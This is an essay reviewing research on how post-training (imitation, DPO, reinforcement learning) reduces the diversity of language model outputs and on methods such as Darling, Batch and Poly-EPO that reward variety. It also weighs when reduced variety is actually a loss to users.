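Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, each with about seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt.

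All the versions start from one base model, which has learned only to predict text. The Think and Instruct models then go through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches them to imitate example answers, DPO trains them on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards single answers that pass automatic checks. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows the average share of the base model's semantic diversity that remains after each stage.

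| Models | After imitation | After DPO | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

DPO is the only stage here that uses item judgments, and a language model made at least some of them. DPO removed 37% of the diversity Instruct still had, but only about a tenth of what Think still had. Think had already lost most of its diversity by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Instruct's imitation stage started from that narrowed model and recovered part of the loss, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to its broader mix of sources. So a drop in diversity after post-training isn't necessarily caused by training on comparisons.

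RL-Zero's 93% suggests that rewarding single answers need not reduce variety much, but the rewards barely improved its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model gets 56% right on a single attempt and the RL-Zero models get between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that has hardly changed will keep its variety whatever the reward was. RL-Zero also had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so its results don't test predictions about the KL-regularised optimum.

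The trade-off between variety and judged quality was sharpest for stories. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, yet an automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Think's stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's but more varied in wording, so counting different phrases would have shown an increase in variety.

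Less variety makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. The base model still reaches only about 80%, below Think's 93% on a single attempt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think scores higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with sixteen (95.7% against 98.2%).

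### Removed errors and merged answers

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that most of the apparent loss isn't a loss of useful information. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on open-ended and controversial questions, sampling five answers to each question from each model. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were also eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model's.

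They attribute the overlap to two changes. The chat model stops producing irrelevant or broken text, and it merges several answers into one. The base model usually answered a controversial question with either yes or no, whereas most of the chat model's answers presented both sides, which is a move from distributional to Overton pluralism.

To check whether the chat model had dropped anything useful, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that were covered least tended to be unhelpful. This check is limited because GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness, so dropping a viewpoint it rated unhelpful would not count as a loss. The word-overlap measure is also flawed, because long answers share more common words even when they make different points.

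Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control explanation on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all responses and among only the correct ones. If, for example, diversity falls by 0.20 among all responses and by 0.12 among correct ones, then 60% of the drop is genuine narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors. Genuine narrowing accounted for 83% of the drop on instruction following, 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that both genuine narrowing and error removal reduce diversity, in proportions that depend on the task.

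I think that verdict is correct for quality control, but merging remains untested. If every answer to a contested question covers both sides, the answers will have similar embeddings, and the measure will show a collapse. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. It may have settled on one view, or it may have begun to present several in each answer. According to a model that checks whether one text implies another, its answers there still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, so answers with similar embeddings can make opposite claims. Merging is a much less plausible explanation for stories, because one story can't replace several.

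Models also fall far short of merging the full range of views into a single answer. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used judgments from 1,208 people in the United States to measure how well eight models represented the range of views on 60 questions. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is full coverage. These scores don't show whether post-training raised or lowered coverage, but they are evidence against assuming that a single answer now contains all the views that used to be spread across separate answers.

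The disagreement is partly because studies measure different things. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that post-trained models were less diverse than base models on a raw measure but more diverse once the measure took quality into account. Suppose 2 of a base model's 16 responses are good and differ from each other, while all 16 of a trained model's responses are good but fall into three kinds. The trained model gives three kinds of good response instead of two, but two of its good responses picked at random are more likely to be alike. Karouzos and colleagues measure this similarity between good responses.

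### Darling

Three recent methods add a reward for variety. Each uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a baseline. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one separately and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce Darling, a method that multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a Bradley-Terry-type reward model for the quality scores. The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval and the average number of responses with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

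| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 8B | Different responses | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | Win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 70B | Different responses | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

The GRPO column is the cleanest evidence here of how a reward for single responses affects variety, because it compares each model before and after training. The smaller model lost more than half of its variety. The larger model started with less variety and lost about a fifth of it.

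Darling did better on both measures, but it also omits a step in which GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Li and colleagues report that omitting this step alone raises the 8B model's win rate to 52.6%, which accounts for more than half of Darling's gain. It raises the number of different responses only to 2.28, so the improvement in variety comes mainly from the new reward. Darling showed no clear advantage in quality on a set of hard prompts, where the 8B model won 31.1% of comparisons when trained with Darling and 33.9% when trained with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

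Two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on maths problems and tested on four competitions. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised average pass@1 by 3.5 points for the 4B model and 1.9 points for the 14B model, and pass@128 by 7.6 and 10.2 points. When the reward favoured unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the 4B model sometimes switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was.

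Darling uses a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent. The classifier was trained on human annotations for ordinary prompts and on a Llama model's labels for maths. The designers chose to multiply quality by variety, partly because this avoids having to set a weight. They did not base this trade-off on anyone's judgments of sets of responses.

Multiplying quality by diversity still implicitly weights one against the other, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero: adding the same constant to every quality score leaves the preferences between single responses unchanged. If a common response has a quality score of 2 and a diversity score of 0.5, and a rare one scores 1 on both, both products are 1. Adding 5 to both quality scores raises the rare response's product to 6 and the common one's to only 3.5.

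### Outcome-based exploration

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained an 8B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model on maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. With GRPO, the models at first solved training problems faster than repeated sampling from the original model did, but after the same large number of samples they had solved fewer in total.

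The models had also tried fewer different answers to the problems they had never solved. A correctness reward gives no signal on a problem where every attempt fails, so Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing spread from problems the models could already solve. If the same thing happens with item judgments, collecting careful judgments for some prompts could also narrow the range of responses to prompts whose responses nobody has judged.

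Of the two main remedies tested, the first gives a bonus to answers that have rarely come up during training. The second, called Batch, penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current group of samples. By the end of training, Batch had a higher pass@32 than GRPO for both models on both training sets, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. But at their best points in training, the two methods were within half a point of each other. The penalty mostly prevents a late decline, which a developer could also avoid by stopping training earlier.

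Batch added variety mainly on problems the models failed to solve. In groups of eight answers, the average number of different answers rose from 4.8 to 5.4 on these problems and stayed at 2.3 on solved ones. The designers set the size of both bonuses and valued variety as a way to find correct answers, without asking anyone whether varied answers were better in themselves.

### Poly-EPO

Poly-EPO multiplies a group's average reward by its diversity, measured here as the share of different strategies among its responses. Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that adds a diversity bonus to each response separately. Both diversity rewards used the same language model to sort solutions by strategy, so the second comparison comes close to isolating the effect of scoring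 whole groups.

Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%, with larger gains as k grew. The original model overtook both versions of GRPO at as few as 32 attempts. Choosing the most common answer worked at least as well with Poly-EPO as with the alternatives, even though Poly-EPO's answers were more spread out. During training, the number of different successful strategies rose under Poly-EPO, stayed flat under GRPO with the bonus and eventually fell under plain GRPO. These strategy counts are weaker evidence than pass@k because the model that counted the strategies also supplied Poly-EPO's reward.

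In two smaller tests with a 1.7B model, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. One test asked for any point on a curve such as y = x² + 3x + 7 and counted each value of x as a different strategy. The points (1, 11) and (2, 17) are both correct, and a user would probably not care which one they got. The test shows that the method produces the variety it rewards. As with Darling, the designers decided how much that variety was worth, and Orney and colleagues report no human judgments of sets.

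### People rating groups of stories

A few researchers have asked people to rate groups of model responses, nearly always stories. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained models to switch between the freer style of a base model and the more reliable style of a post-trained one. On 50 topics, three annotators compared five stories from the new model with five from an ordinary post-trained model. They judged the new model's stories more creative in 70.3% of cases.

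In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) had three raters score sets of five stories for quality and diversity, with 30 prompts per model. In training, they chose to reward groups of stories that were spread evenly over nine genres, as well as over styles and tones. They caution that the quality of the stories may have influenced the diversity ratings.

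*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) gives some reason for that worry. Seven annotators rated groups of five stories from different sampling methods on a five-point scale. A naive method scored 2.14 for diversity and 1.53 for correct, coherent language. Sampling only from the most likely words scored 3.38 and 3.94. The second method may have produced more varied stories, or the annotators may have had trouble seeing variety in broken text.

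No published study appears to compare people's ratings of groups with the same people's ratings of the individual responses. Sahu and colleagues come closest, but they used automatic scores for the single stories. GPT-5-mini rated the new model's stories lower for coherence and relevance than the post-trained model's in all five model families and sizes tested. A second automatic scorer, based on human preferences about writing, gave the new model's stories higher scores in four of the five. So a group of stories can seem more creative even though the individual stories score worse on some qualities. But the judge and the question changed along with the group size, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

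*Artificial Hivemind* already provides much of the material for a proper test. It includes 50 open-ended prompts, with 15 distinct responses to each and 25 human ratings of each response, along with comparisons between pairs. Researchers could ask new annotators to rate these responses singly and to choose which of several groups of five they would rather receive. If the average or best single rating in a group predicted their choices, item judgments would be enough for that use. If people consistently gave up some quality for variety, the results would show how much.

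### When less variety is a loss

Lower diversity does not by itself violate a preference. Annotators who compare single responses express no view about variety, so a model can become repetitive without contradicting their judgments. Someone who receives one response, and whose preferences satisfy mixture independence, has no reason to want the model's responses to vary.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a single place to buy a leather wallet. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times, while the model trained with Darling suggested Bellroy twice, Fossil once and Coach once. If most shoppers are happy with Amazon, the original model may serve each of them well. Someone who objects to sending every shopper to the same company has a preference about the whole set of answers. Competitors or regulators might hold that preference even if the shoppers don't.

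Even a user who can choose among many responses may gain from a narrower model. If the 97% win rate for Think's and Instruct's stories holds for every sampled pair, and the judge ranks stories consistently, a single story from either model beats all of 16 base stories at least 61% of the time. The narrower model is worse for a user who wants to read several different stories.

High diversity isn't evidence of satisfied preferences either. Lake and colleagues show one base Llama answer that is a useless block of computer code, which makes the set of answers more varied but no more helpful. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could keep its measured diversity while eliminating a viewpoint. For a reader who holds that viewpoint, such a model would be worse than a repetitive one that always included it.
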